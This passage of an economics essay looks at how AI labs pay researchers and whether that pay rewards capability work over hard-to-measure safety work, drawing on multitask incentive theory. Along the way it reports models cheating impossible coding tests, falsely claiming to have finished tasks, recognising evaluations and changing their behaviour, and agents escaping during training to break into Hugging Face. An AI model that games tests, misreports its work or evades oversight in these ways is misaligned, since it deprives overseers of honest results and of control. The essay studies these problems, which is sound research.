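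The remaining two reasons concern systems that don't exist yet. Findings from today's AI may not apply to more capable AI, just as findings from mice may not apply to humans. And if AI systems become far more capable than people, researchers may have to prepare for them without having studied anything similar.

The problem with mice has eased since he wrote the essay, when few AI systems seemed to deceive their supervisors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites developers' own findings on recent models. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 percent of samples. Safety researchers can count these failures and try to reduce them.

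The Armstrong problem now looks worse. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release about an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behavior to match. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs of this awareness had risen from 2 percent to 20.6 percent in an experimental OpenAI training run.

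These findings make good scores harder to interpret, but they don't show that the scores are misleading, because a model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave worse outside it. If the researcher trains a model until her check no longer detects hidden aims, she may have removed the aims or taught the model to recognize the check. Her manager sees the same result in either case, and repeating the check wouldn't show which had happened.

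In 2025, Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* acknowledged that the company's measurements of alignment focused on "relatively surface-level properties". The company thought these were enough for the chatbots of the time, but not for future systems working in high-stakes settings that nobody could anticipate. Testing has improved somewhat since then. In some of their experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more aware of being tested, so a lab can watch for this awareness, but only by counting the signs it knows how to detect.

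### Safety tasks from easiest to hardest to measure

The table gives a rough ordering. A safety case is an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users when they are wrong.

| Safety task | What a manager can count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Making a model refuse plainly harmful requests | Refusals | A model that refuses harmless requests too also scores well |
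| Making it resist jailbreaks | Known attacks that succeed | Attackers invent new ones |
| Reducing a specified fault, such as sycophancy | Scores on several benchmarks | The benchmarks may miss other forms of the fault |
| Preventing very rare failures | Usually nothing | Too few events to count |
| Checking for hidden aims | Suspicious behavior found | The model may recognize the check |
| Judging whether a safety case is sound | Very little before the system is in use | Experts may share the same mistakes |

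Even the easier tasks in the table are awkward to measure. Anthropic points out that a jailbreak matters only if the model's answer would help someone do real harm. A test that counts every answer as a failure gives the same weight to a useless answer and a dangerous one.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. For example, people easily recognize a bus in a photograph, though they would struggle to write down the rule they use. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment of them is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think a safety case depends on several such tasks.

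One hard-to-measure task is deciding how well a test result predicts what the model will do in the world. Another is combining evidence from several tests. Suppose a lab runs five tests, each with a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But suppose all five depend on the model being unable to recognize a test, and there is a 5 percent chance that it can, which would make every test useless. The chance that all five miss is then at least 5 percent, or 5,000 times higher, even if the lab ran each test perfectly.

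Much of the daily work behind a safety case, such as writing code for experiments, is easy to check. A manager can see that a researcher has finished 20 experiments without knowing whether they show that the model is safe. The manager could rely on judgment instead of scores, as many employers do. Gibbons notes that about half of a worker's pay at Lincoln Electric, a company famous for its piece rates, was a bonus based on the supervisor's assessment. That works if the supervisor can recognize good work, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that supervisors can do so for the hardest safety tasks.

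### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Some safety scores go up just because a model becomes more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how common this was. They statistically combined results from 12 benchmarks, in subjects like mathematics and reasoning, into a single capability score for each of a few dozen language models. Then they tested whether the models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative one would mean more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

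| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less social stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
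| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5 percent. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated strongly with general capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting general capability gains as progress on safety.

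A small change in how a lab calculates a safety score can greatly change how closely the score tracks capability. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across language models, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A formula that isolates the calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. A manager who rewarded staff for better Brier scores would mostly be rewarding capability work.

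Negative correlations with capability can instead hide good safety work. If sycophancy gets worse as models become more capable, a researcher could do excellent work on reducing it and still see the score fall when her company releases its next model.

These figures come from older models, including Llama 3 and Mixtral, and the correlations may be quite different for the models of 2026. Correlations are also limited evidence about incentives. Gibbons, explaining Baker, warns that a measure can move closely with the principal's goal and still be a bad basis for pay. A division's earnings and its company's share price may both rise in a boom, but a manager paid on earnings can still neglect the long run. So the table doesn't show what a researcher would do if her bonus depended on one of these benchmarks. If she has to work with a fixed model, she can't raise the score by switching to a bigger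 one, and the correlation is less of a concern. Ren and colleagues mention this safeguard but say researchers have tended to ignore such norms.

### Safety work that can be scored

The best evidence that some safety work can be measured is a study by Chen and colleagues, published in August 2026. They chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, and assigned one fixed model to each. Five copies of an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each fault in parallel. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

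Chen and colleagues tried to limit distortion. The agents had to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved every one. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified. The researchers also hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents, and the best method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. This is roughly what Baker's model would predict, and it suggests that labs can reduce distortion by scoring the same fault in several ways.

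They also asked 28 people with experience in safety research to propose methods for seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

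In another test, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the agent had raised the model's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65 percent. The released version, with all of Anthropic's training, scored 72 percent.

So a lab can score this part of safety work quickly and cheaply. But people had already identified the faults and built the tests, and Chen and colleagues say the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. If AI agents take over the work that is easy to score, the safety work left to human employees will be harder to measure, on average, than the work they do today. Premise 2 would then describe people's jobs more accurately, even as the measurement of safety as a whole improved.

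### Flaws in capability measures

Capability work isn't perfectly measurable either. Anthropic notes that models quickly reach the top of many capability benchmarks, which then stop showing progress, and that high scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. The share for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI audited problems that models often failed. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Bonuses tied to this benchmark would therefore have distorted researchers' incentives too.

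Mistakes in measuring safety can be harder to correct than mistakes in measuring coding ability. If a coding assistant scores well but writes bad code, programmers will find out when they use it, and the company can change the model or the benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if a safety assessment is too optimistic, a lab may release a dangerous system before anyone notices. Science often recovers from bad judgment because later experiments expose it, but that is less reassuring when the error is exposed by an accident.

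### How large the difference is

Nobody seems to have estimated Baker's angle for the measures a real AI lab uses, so we can't put a single figure on the gap. It looks small for specified faults with several good benchmarks. For example, a manager can compare two researchers' results on sycophancy about as fairly as their results on coding, and may learn within a day whose are better. The gap is very large for rare failures, hidden aims and the soundness of a safety case, because even an expensive set of tests may not distinguish good work from bad.

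Premise 2 therefore holds for some of the most important safety work but not for much of the rest. This mix creates a multitask problem within safety teams as well. If a lab starts rewarding its safety researchers for better jailbreak scores, they have a reason to work on jailbreaks instead of the check for hidden aims. The lab's measured safety could then improve while they neglect the work that its measures miss.

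## What staff in private AI labs are rewarded for

Premise 3 is that private labs reward measured output strongly. The strength of the reward depends on how much pay changes with measured output, not on how high pay is. Staff at the leading AI companies earn enormous sums, but a researcher paid $3 million regardless of her benchmark score is on flat pay. Someone who earns $100,000 and would earn double for a better score has a very strong incentive to improve it.

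A staff member's score could affect her income through her salary and bonus, her shares in the company, a promotion, or a job offer from a rival. Press reports contain much more information about how much people earn than about what they are paid for.

### Salaries and bonuses

OpenAI's British subsidiary employed 110 people on average in 2025. According to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, its accounts list £87 million in pay and £168 million in share-based compensation, or roughly £790,000 and £1.5 million per employee. The share-based figure is a cost the company booked, and staff didn't receive it in cash. Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) puts the combined average at $3.1 million, about double the year before. The 110 employees include sales, marketing and government affairs staff, who probably earn less than the researchers. These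 totals don't separate pay that depends on results from pay that doesn't.

In August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a special bonus for about 1,000 people, around a third of the workforce. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*, reported that the most sought-after researchers would get several million dollars and engineers would get hundreds of thousands, paid quarterly over two years, with a choice of cash, stock or both. NDTV traced the story to *The Verge*.

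The amounts varied with role and seniority, and Altman gave "movement in the market" as the reason. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a better benchmark score next quarter would increase anyone's payment. OpenAI seems to have been paying people for being hard to replace, and probably for staying. The award covered safety researchers as well as staff in applied engineering and scaling. If both groups received similar amounts, it gave nobody a reason to prefer capability work. But Gülen gives no breakdown by team, so safety staff may have received less.

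### Company shares

OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article by Berber Jin and colleagues (reposted by Low, 2026). The awards came to 46.2 percent of revenue, compared with 14.6 percent at Google and an average of about 6 percent at 18 technology companies shortly before those companies went public (The Decoder, *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*). OpenAI's percentage is based on a projection for 2025 that the company showed investors that summer. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) repeats the percentage without that caveat.

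In companies as large as Anthropic and OpenAI, shares reward individual work very weakly. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, about 600 employees held equity worth more than $100 million each, according to International Business Times' *Stock Options vs. RSUs Explained*. An employee with $100 million in shares when the company is worth $1.3 trillion, roughly its value after the first day of trading, owns about one part in 13,000 of it. If her work adds $10 million to the company's value, her shares gain about $770. For the same $10 million increase, an OpenAI employee holding one average award at the company's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion would gain $30.

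A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the first employee $10 million. Her shares give her a strong reason to want the company to succeed, but almost no reason to spend another evening on the benchmark. This is different for someone whose decision can move the share price, such as a person who can delay a release.

Shares also reward employees for staying. International Business Times describes a common schedule in which an employee receives nothing for the first year, a quarter of the award at the end of it, and the rest over the next three years. Anyone who leaves early usually loses the remainder. Newser's *OpenAI Showers Workers With Record $1.5M Stock Packages* (2025) reports that OpenAI dropped a rule requiring new staff to stay six months before any of their equity vested, or became theirs. A vesting schedule gives the researcher a reason to keep her job, but it affects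 how she divides her week only if neglecting the benchmark could get her fired.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owns no equity in the company, and Fore puts his 2024 salary at $76,001. He was already a billionaire with other investments, so he isn't a typical employee. Still, OpenAI has raced hard under him, which should lower expectations of what removing everyone else's shares would achieve.

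### Who bears the loss

Owning shares could make staff more careful if an accident would lower the share price. Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 2 addresses a similar question, about a worker who produces output and also looks after an asset, such as a shop's reputation. Output is worth B(t₁) and the asset's value changes by V(t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are her efforts on the two tasks. Her employer can measure output, perhaps with error, but can't measure how well she looks after the asset. Whoever owns the asset gets the change in its value.

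Suppose that, as in Proposition 1, the two tasks are perfect substitutes, and that dividing the worker's baseline effort between them is worth more than the best anyone could get from either task alone. If the employer owns the asset, the best contract is flat pay, because any bonus for output would draw all her effort away from the asset. If she owns the asset, flat pay would lead her to spend all her effort on it, so the other party has to reward output strongly.

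Holmström and Milgrom use fast-food chains as an example. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales, kept the remainder, and gained if the restaurant became more valuable. The manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentives.

An AI researcher who owns 1/13,000 of her company is much closer to the restaurant manager. Proposition 2 therefore implies that a private lab worried about its own long-run value should already give her weak rewards for output. With smoother costs, the best reward needn't be zero, but it is still smaller than an owner would need. The proposition shows only that an owner who understood the problem would want to do this, not that labs do.

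The larger difficulty is that a lab's value to its owners reflects only the losses that reach them. Suppose a unit of capability work adds 3 to that value and a unit of safety work prevents 6 of harm. If all the harm would fall on the company while a researcher still held her shares, the shares would reward safety work twice as strongly as capability work. If only a quarter of it would, a unit of safety work would be worth 1.5 to shareholders, and her shares would reward capability work twice as strongly as safety work. Giving her more shares strengthens both rewards but leaves their ratio unchanged. In Baker's terms, the share price is a distorted measure.

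Shares therefore give staff the most reason to prevent failures that customers notice quickly and the company pays for, such as a coding assistant that deletes customers' files. They give less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't customers and can't sue. Their value also can't fall below zero, so a disaster that did $10 trillion of damage would cost Anthropic's shareholders no more than one that did $1.3 trillion. Shares add no reason to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone, because shareholders would be no worse off than anybody else.

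Even a public failure may not cost shareholders much. Infobae reports that in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped during training and broke into Hugging Face. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, OpenAI was reportedly seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation by the autumn, up from $852 billion in March. This is weak evidence, since the figure might have been higher without the break-in, but it doesn't suggest that investors punished the company severely.

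Staff can also sell their shares before any harm appears, which weakens the protection further. In December 2024, Goldman (2024) reported that about 400 current and former OpenAI employees could sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank. In October 2025, about 600 people sold $6.6 billion of OpenAI stock, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the other 525 sold an average of $8.3 million each. Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) put the total cashed out by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at $14 billion by June 2026. That August, OpenAI bought back another $7 billion of shares from its employees, according to Rahmoune's *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (2026).

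Companies can make staff wait longer to sell their shares. OpenAI let people sell in the 2025 round only if they had held their shares for two years. Anthropic allowed employees other than its founders to sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and up to another 35 percent after its results for the 2026 financial year. But if a careless safety check leads to an accident three years later, the person who did the check may already have sold much of her stock.

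### Paying risk evaluators in cash

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes paying cash to the people who decide whether a model is safe to build and release. They receive much of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if their employer stopped releasing models. An evaluator with $10 million in shares would lose $500,000 if her warning lowered the share price by 5 percent.

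This conflict of interest is separate from the multitask problem. An evaluator may work hard at checking a model for hidden aims and still describe an ambiguous result too favorably. Paying her in cash instead of equity would remove one reason to do that, but it wouldn't make her check more thoroughly, and she would still depend on the company for her job and promotion.

The post quotes an objection that equity makes a warning more credible, because colleagues and outsiders have more reason to believe an evaluator who loses a fortune by giving it. The post replies that a company's response to a risk estimate shouldn't depend on how much the estimate cost the person who made it. The objector agreed, but doubted that companies would have such a well-run process, and still favored cash on balance.

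Other critics worried about the expense of replacing equity with cash. One estimated that a mid-level engineer or researcher earns $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of 1,000 people would take roughly $600 million a year. But evaluators are a small part of the workforce, and replacing the equity of 50 of them at the same rates would take about $30 million a year. The expense matters even less now that OpenAI can spend $7 billion on its employees' shares.

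Deciding who counts as an evaluator seems harder. The post's main examples are company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers (who attack a model to find its weaknesses). One commenter would have preferred that no technical or policy employee held equity, because many people influence a release. Another thought a narrow definition would make it harder for staff to move between evaluation and other jobs.

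One suggestion was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. It would tie the reward to the right outcome, but someone would have to judge whether that outcome had happened, perhaps decades later. Another suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then award them a huge prize. The objection was that this would exclude competent people without savings and leave the others open to influence from whoever paid their bills in the meantime.

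Proposition 2 suggests that paying an evaluator in cash instead of shares also removes her financial reason to prevent accidents that would hurt the company. That may be acceptable if the dangers she looks for would mainly harm outsiders, but it is less attractive for ordinary product failures.

Anthropic already applies a similar idea to part of its board. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees generally elect a majority of the board. But the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees, many of whom have large fortunes in the company's stock, can together overrule the trust.

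### Promotion and standing inside the lab

Promotion may well be the most important of the four channels, and outsiders know the least about it. Press reports on OpenAI's pay give amounts but no criteria for promotion or for the size of a stock award. SmartAsset, a financial-advice site, notes that the company's hiring materials don't set out one standard award. According to Fore, OpenAI emphasizes demonstrated ability, technical depth and commitment to its mission in its job advertisements. A manager could see those qualities in either a benchmark record or a careful investigation that found nothing.

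Promotion eventually brings more money. The August 2025 award rose with seniority, so if managers promoted people for their benchmark scores, the award indirectly rewarded those scores after a delay. The size of this effect depends on how managers decide promotions, which the reports leave out.

Labs also have a reason to avoid strong individual rewards, even for capability work. Hundreds of people may contribute to one model, and a benchmark can measure that model precisely without showing who improved it. Holmström and Milgrom warn that if people divide their time between their own projects and a team's, rewarding their own projects draws them away from the team's, where individual contributions are hard to identify. They thought piece rates might work especially badly in large hierarchies for this reason. A well-run lab might therefore reward a whole team for its model's scores, which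 would give each member a weaker incentive.

Several better-known facts about safety at AI companies are about management's priorities. Olson (2026) wrote in a March Bloomberg Opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, but called the underlying estimate rough. In 2024, OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people, and in 2026 it closed its Mission Alignment team. Both times, the company said it was moving people or their work into other teams.

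A lab has few safety staff when management chooses to fund few safety jobs, but the headcount doesn't show what those staff must do to get a raise. A lab could employ ten safety researchers on flat pay, or a thousand whose bonuses depend on jailbreak scores. For the number of jobs to grow, management would have to want more safety work, whatever the pay scheme.

Closing a team may still affect individual choices, because a researcher who has watched two safety teams disappear could reasonably conclude that capability work is a more secure career. Infobae reports that one of OpenAI's safety leads resigned in October 2026, calling the internal culture broken and saying that AI companies weren't being careful enough. If colleagues there have little respect for safety work, staff have less incentive to do it, but one person's resignation is weak evidence of how several thousand others experience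 their jobs.

### Offers from rivals

In the summer of 2025, Meta began offering researchers at other companies packages worth up to $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Some of this was cash, and some replaced the equity that recruits gave up by leaving. Altman complained of $100 million bonuses and said nobody had accepted one, but Meta later hired more than 20 people from OpenAI. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package that reportedly included $1.5 billion in bonuses, then joined Meta a few months later.

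Most of the hires named in press reports had built well-known systems. Shengjia Zhao was one of the creators of ChatGPT, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung had worked on reasoning models, and Ruoming Pang had run Apple's AI models. Reporters tend to name famous people, so they may have left out less visible safety researchers. But a rival lab can judge a released model from outside, while it would struggle to judge a private check that found no hidden aims in a model.

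Even a small chance of such an offer can be a strong incentive. Suppose a visible success raises the researcher's chance of a $100 million offer from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. That increase is worth $100,000 to her on average, compared with the $770 that a $10 million contribution added to her Anthropic shares. The probabilities are invented, but the comparison suggests that the strongest reward for visible capability work may be the chance of an offer from another company.

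### Competition and the bonus

Competition for talent can also change what an employer pays for. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2015) models the multitask problem with two tasks, where more effort on one makes effort on the other harder. Workers do the unmeasured task only because they care about it. Talented workers produce more measured output from the same effort, but only the worker knows how talented she is.

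If competing labs offered high salaries for talent, less talented people would claim to have it. A high bonus rate with a lower salary appeals mainly to people who expect to produce a lot, so labs can use the bonus to sort applicants. But sorting requires a higher bonus rate than labs would set if they could see talent directly, and the higher rate leads staff to put less effort into the unmeasured task.

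The earlier example fits this model, with k at 0.5 and a unit of either task worth 3 to the lab. The best bonus rate was 1.5, at which the researcher did 4 units of capability work and 1 of safety work. If a talented colleague produces an extra half unit of capability from the same effort, the lab gains 1.5 and the bonus pays him half of that, or 0.75. Competition forces labs to pay him the other 0.75 as salary, which a less talented person could collect by posing as talented.

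At a bonus rate of 2.25, the salary premium falls to 0.375. The higher rate also makes anyone who accepts it divide their effort badly, and under competition the worker bears that loss, which is 0.375 as well. Posing as talented no longer pays. But the talented researcher now does 5 units of capability work and only half a unit of safety work. (In this example, less talented people have to make up at least two thirds of the workforce, or the market has no stable outcome of this kind.)

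A single employer would instead set the rate too low for everyone except the talented researcher, whose rate would return to 1.5. The lower rate for the others would let the employer pay him less. If one researcher in five is talented, the others' rate is about 1.4 in the example. Bénabou and Tirole find that overall welfare first rises and then falls as competition for workers intensifies.

Some of these assumptions fit AI labs well. Companies compete hard for researchers, and important safety work is hard to measure. The assumption that employers can't see how talented people are is less plausible for top researchers, since Mark Zuckerberg could draw up a list of the ones he wanted for Meta. It may be more realistic for junior staff. The model also assumes that everyone cares equally about the unmeasured task, but AI researchers differ a great deal in how much they care about safety.

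The pay that companies offered fits the model less well. Faced with Meta's offers, OpenAI gave out awards by role and seniority and let new staff's shares vest sooner. These changes raised pay without any reported increase in the reward for each extra unit of output. They would also be poor ways to sort applicants by talent, since less talented employees benefit from early vesting too. Competition has clearly raised pay in AI, but there is little direct evidence that it has produced the bonus culture in the model.

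Better measurement of safety would change the prediction. In an extension, employers can measure both tasks, but with some error, and competition leads them to over-reward talented workers for both. The tilt towards capability grows as the measure of safety gets noisier. The absolute amount of safety work could still rise if talented workers were also much better at it or hardly minded risk in their pay.

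Bénabou and Tirole also consider a legal cap on bonuses. In the basic model, a cap set at the best rate removes the distortion because companies can't use higher bonuses to attract talent. But companies may compete with other rewards, such as outside work or easier terms for quitting, and the cap can then leave everyone worse off.

The case for state ownership therefore depends partly on how many employers compete for staff. If the government took over every frontier lab in the country, it would be nearly the only employer, and the pressure to outbid rivals would largely disappear. Schneier and Sanders would nationalize only OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google, Meta and xAI could keep making offers to the staff of those two labs.

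## Whether government work carries weaker rewards

Premise 4 is that a government lab would reward measured output less than a private lab does. Civil servants don't receive shares in their agency, so that reward would disappear, but shares in a huge company barely reward individual work. Promotion and the chance of an offer from a rival looked like stronger rewards in private labs, and it is much less obvious that state ownership would weaken those.

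*Incentives in Markets, Firms and Governments* (Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian, 2004) makes the best theoretical case that government work could carry weaker rewards. They argue that governments run schools and pension funds themselves, instead of paying private firms to do it, because strong rewards do a lot of damage in some kinds of work and a government may be the only employer able to keep its rewards weak.

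### Productive and wasteful effort

The main example is a teacher. Her productive effort increases what a child knows and raises the child's test score. Her wasteful effort, such as drilling the class on likely exam questions, also raises the score but doesn't teach the child much. Parents care about knowledge but see only the score.

At the start of each year, parents offer the teacher a wage based on how able she seems from her past scores. She gets no bonus, but a better score this year raises her pay in later years. Economists call this incentive "career concerns", and Holmström was the first to model it in this form.

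Suppose one extra point on this year's test raises the parents' estimate of her ability by half a point. Later scores gradually correct the estimate, so the effect shrinks to a quarter of a point the year after, then an eighth. If she values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's, the extra point is worth 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.09 and so on, or about 0.82 in total. In symbols, with δ for how much she values next year's money and β for how far one point moves the estimate, the strength of her reward is

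X = δβ / (1 − δ(1 − β)).

The estimate moves further when the test is less noisy, so a precise benchmark strengthens a researcher's career concerns even if it isn't in her contract.

Because parents know that teachers drill, they discount every score. The average teacher so gains nothing from drilling, but any teacher who stopped would look less able than she is.

### A worked example

Let productive effort g add 2√g to what the child knows, and let wasteful effort b add c × 2√b to the score. The factor c measures how easily wasteful effort inflates the score. Each unit of either effort costs the teacher 1. If her reward is X per point, she chooses the efforts that maximize

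X(2√g + 2c√b) − g − b,

which gives g = X² and b = c²X². What the child learns, minus the cost of all her effort, is then 2X − (1 + c²)X². This is largest when X = 1/(1 + c²).

| c | Best reward | Productive effort | Wasteful effort | Net value | Net value at a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 | −3 |

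If nobody can inflate the score, the teacher should keep the full value of what she adds. If inflating it is easy, a reward of 1 is worse than no reward at all, because she spends 4 units of effort on drilling and 1 on teaching. (This is the distortion that Baker described, and 1/(1 + c²) is his cos²θ for this score.)

The example supports weaker rewards because they reduce wasted effort, but the case for a government lab needs them to shift effort into productive work. Wasteful effort is c² times productive effort at any reward level. When c is 2, cutting the reward from 1 to 0.2 reduces drilling from 4 units to 0.16, but it also reduces teaching from 1 unit to 0.04. None of the effort saved on drilling goes into teaching. Society still gains, because the reduction in wasted effort outweighs the loss of teaching.

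Acemoglu and colleagues assume that all effort is unpleasant, so the teacher in their model does no work when pay is completely flat. The case for flat pay in a government lab therefore depends on Holmström and Milgrom's assumption that people will work without a reward.

The two kinds of effort also don't correspond to capability and safety work. In an AI lab, wasteful effort would be, for example, tuning an AI model to the format of a benchmark's questions or to a known list of jailbreaks. Weaker rewards should reduce both kinds of tuning. The economic model has no bearing on whether the researcher then spends more time checking for hidden aims.

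### Why private employers may fail to weaken rewards

Under Holmström and Milgrom's formula, a private lab that valued safety work enough would weaken the rewards it offers, which is a difficulty for supporters of state ownership. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that a private employer may want weak rewards but be unable to keep to them.

A teacher who sells her services directly to parents can't escape the reward, because competing parents will always pay more for someone who looks more able. A school can weaken the reward by putting teachers in teams and publishing only each team's average score. In a team of four, one teacher's extra point raises the average by a quarter of a point, so her reward falls from about 0.82 to about 0.2, which is the best reward when c is 2. If outsiders and the school's owner see only the average, competing schools will settle on the right team size by themselves.

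If the owner can see each teacher's own results, the owner has a reason to reward individual scores privately, whatever the school has promised. Parents will pay more next year if the school's average rises, and they can't see how the owner rewards the staff. Larger teams help only if the owner sees each teacher's results fairly imprecisely. If the owner sees individual scores as clearly as parents would in an open market, the school ends up rewarding them as excessively as the market would.

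This fits an AI lab quite well. Customers and investors see the model's benchmark scores, but managers have a much better idea than they do of who raised them. If a lab announced that it no longer promotes people for benchmark results, outsiders could hardly check.

But Acemoglu and colleagues leave out some ways a private company could commit itself to weak rewards. They set aside reputation and nonprofits, and they note that many retailers and financial firms advertise that their staff don't work on commission. An AI lab might likewise let an outside auditor examine its promotion decisions. The model shows that private employers can get stuck with strong rewards, but not how often this happens.

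### Three reasons why a government might succeed

Suppose a politician runs all the schools, sees every teacher's results and wants voters to think she is competent. Acemoglu and colleagues give three reasons why she might still keep teachers' rewards weak.

If her ability has no effect on test scores, high scores don't make her look good, so she has no reason to reward teachers secretly for raising them.

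If the politician's ability does matter, she may get only part of the credit. Some influences on test scores, such as a hard exam, affect every school in the same year. When private schools compete, parents can allow for this shared luck by comparing schools, which economists call yardstick competition. When the state runs every school, voters have nothing to compare them with and can't tell good management from an easy exam. The politician therefore gains less from a higher score and passes on a weaker reward to the teachers.

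She may also lose office for unrelated reasons, such as a scandal or a recession, which makes her care less about how she will look later. In the earlier example, if she has a 20 percent chance of losing office this way each year, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the reward from 0.82 to about 0.56. When c is 1, the smaller reward raises net value from 0.30 to 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5. At an 80 percent chance, the reward drops to about 0.10 and net value to 0.18, lower than under private ownership. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that state operation works best in stable political systems.

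The first reason probably wouldn't apply to a government AI lab. A president who had taken over the leading labs would expect credit for their successes, and would have real influence on those successes through decisions about chips, money and leadership.

The second has two weaknesses. A benchmark with fixed questions is equally hard every year, so its scores contain little of the shared luck that protects the politician. The government would also need to remove the competition. If it bought only OpenAI and Anthropic, as Schneier and Sanders propose, voters could compare the public labs with Google. If it bought every American lab, voters could still compare them with a Chinese one.

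Acemoglu and colleagues accept that a government may give its staff stronger rewards than private firms do when shared luck is small and the politician has a lot of influence over the results. State operation then makes matters worse. The third reason is more convincing, because presidents do lose office over things unrelated to AI. But a president with only two years left might want a success quickly.

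Their evidence from outside the classroom comes mostly from pensions. Malaysia's state-run fund cost about $10 a year per active member to administer, compared with about $52 in Chile, where private firms competed for customers. Much of the extra money went to advertising and to sales agents who persuaded people to switch funds. This suggests that competition can lead firms to spend a lot on wasteful effort, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

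Some of their evidence from schools fits poorly with premise 4. They cite research that found more cheating by Chicago teachers after the city attached higher stakes to test scores, and research that found Virginia school districts served higher-calorie lunches on important test days. These were public schools, so a state employer can evidently create strong rewards when politicians decide to measure something.

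### Many goals and many masters

*The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) gives several reasons why agencies offer their staff weak formal rewards. Private owners mostly want profit, but an agency has several goals, some of which nobody can measure. Even when officials can measure two goals, they may disagree about how to weigh them. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, has to cut pollution at a "reasonable" cost to industry, and a bonus formula would need an exact number for what is reasonable. Another reason is that an agency's owners are the public, whose members want different things and change their minds.

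Tirole thought career concerns were at least as common in government as in private firms, because officials want promotion, re-election or a later job in business. In his model, which is based on work with Mathias Dewatripont, these concerns can lead an official to focus on a single task.

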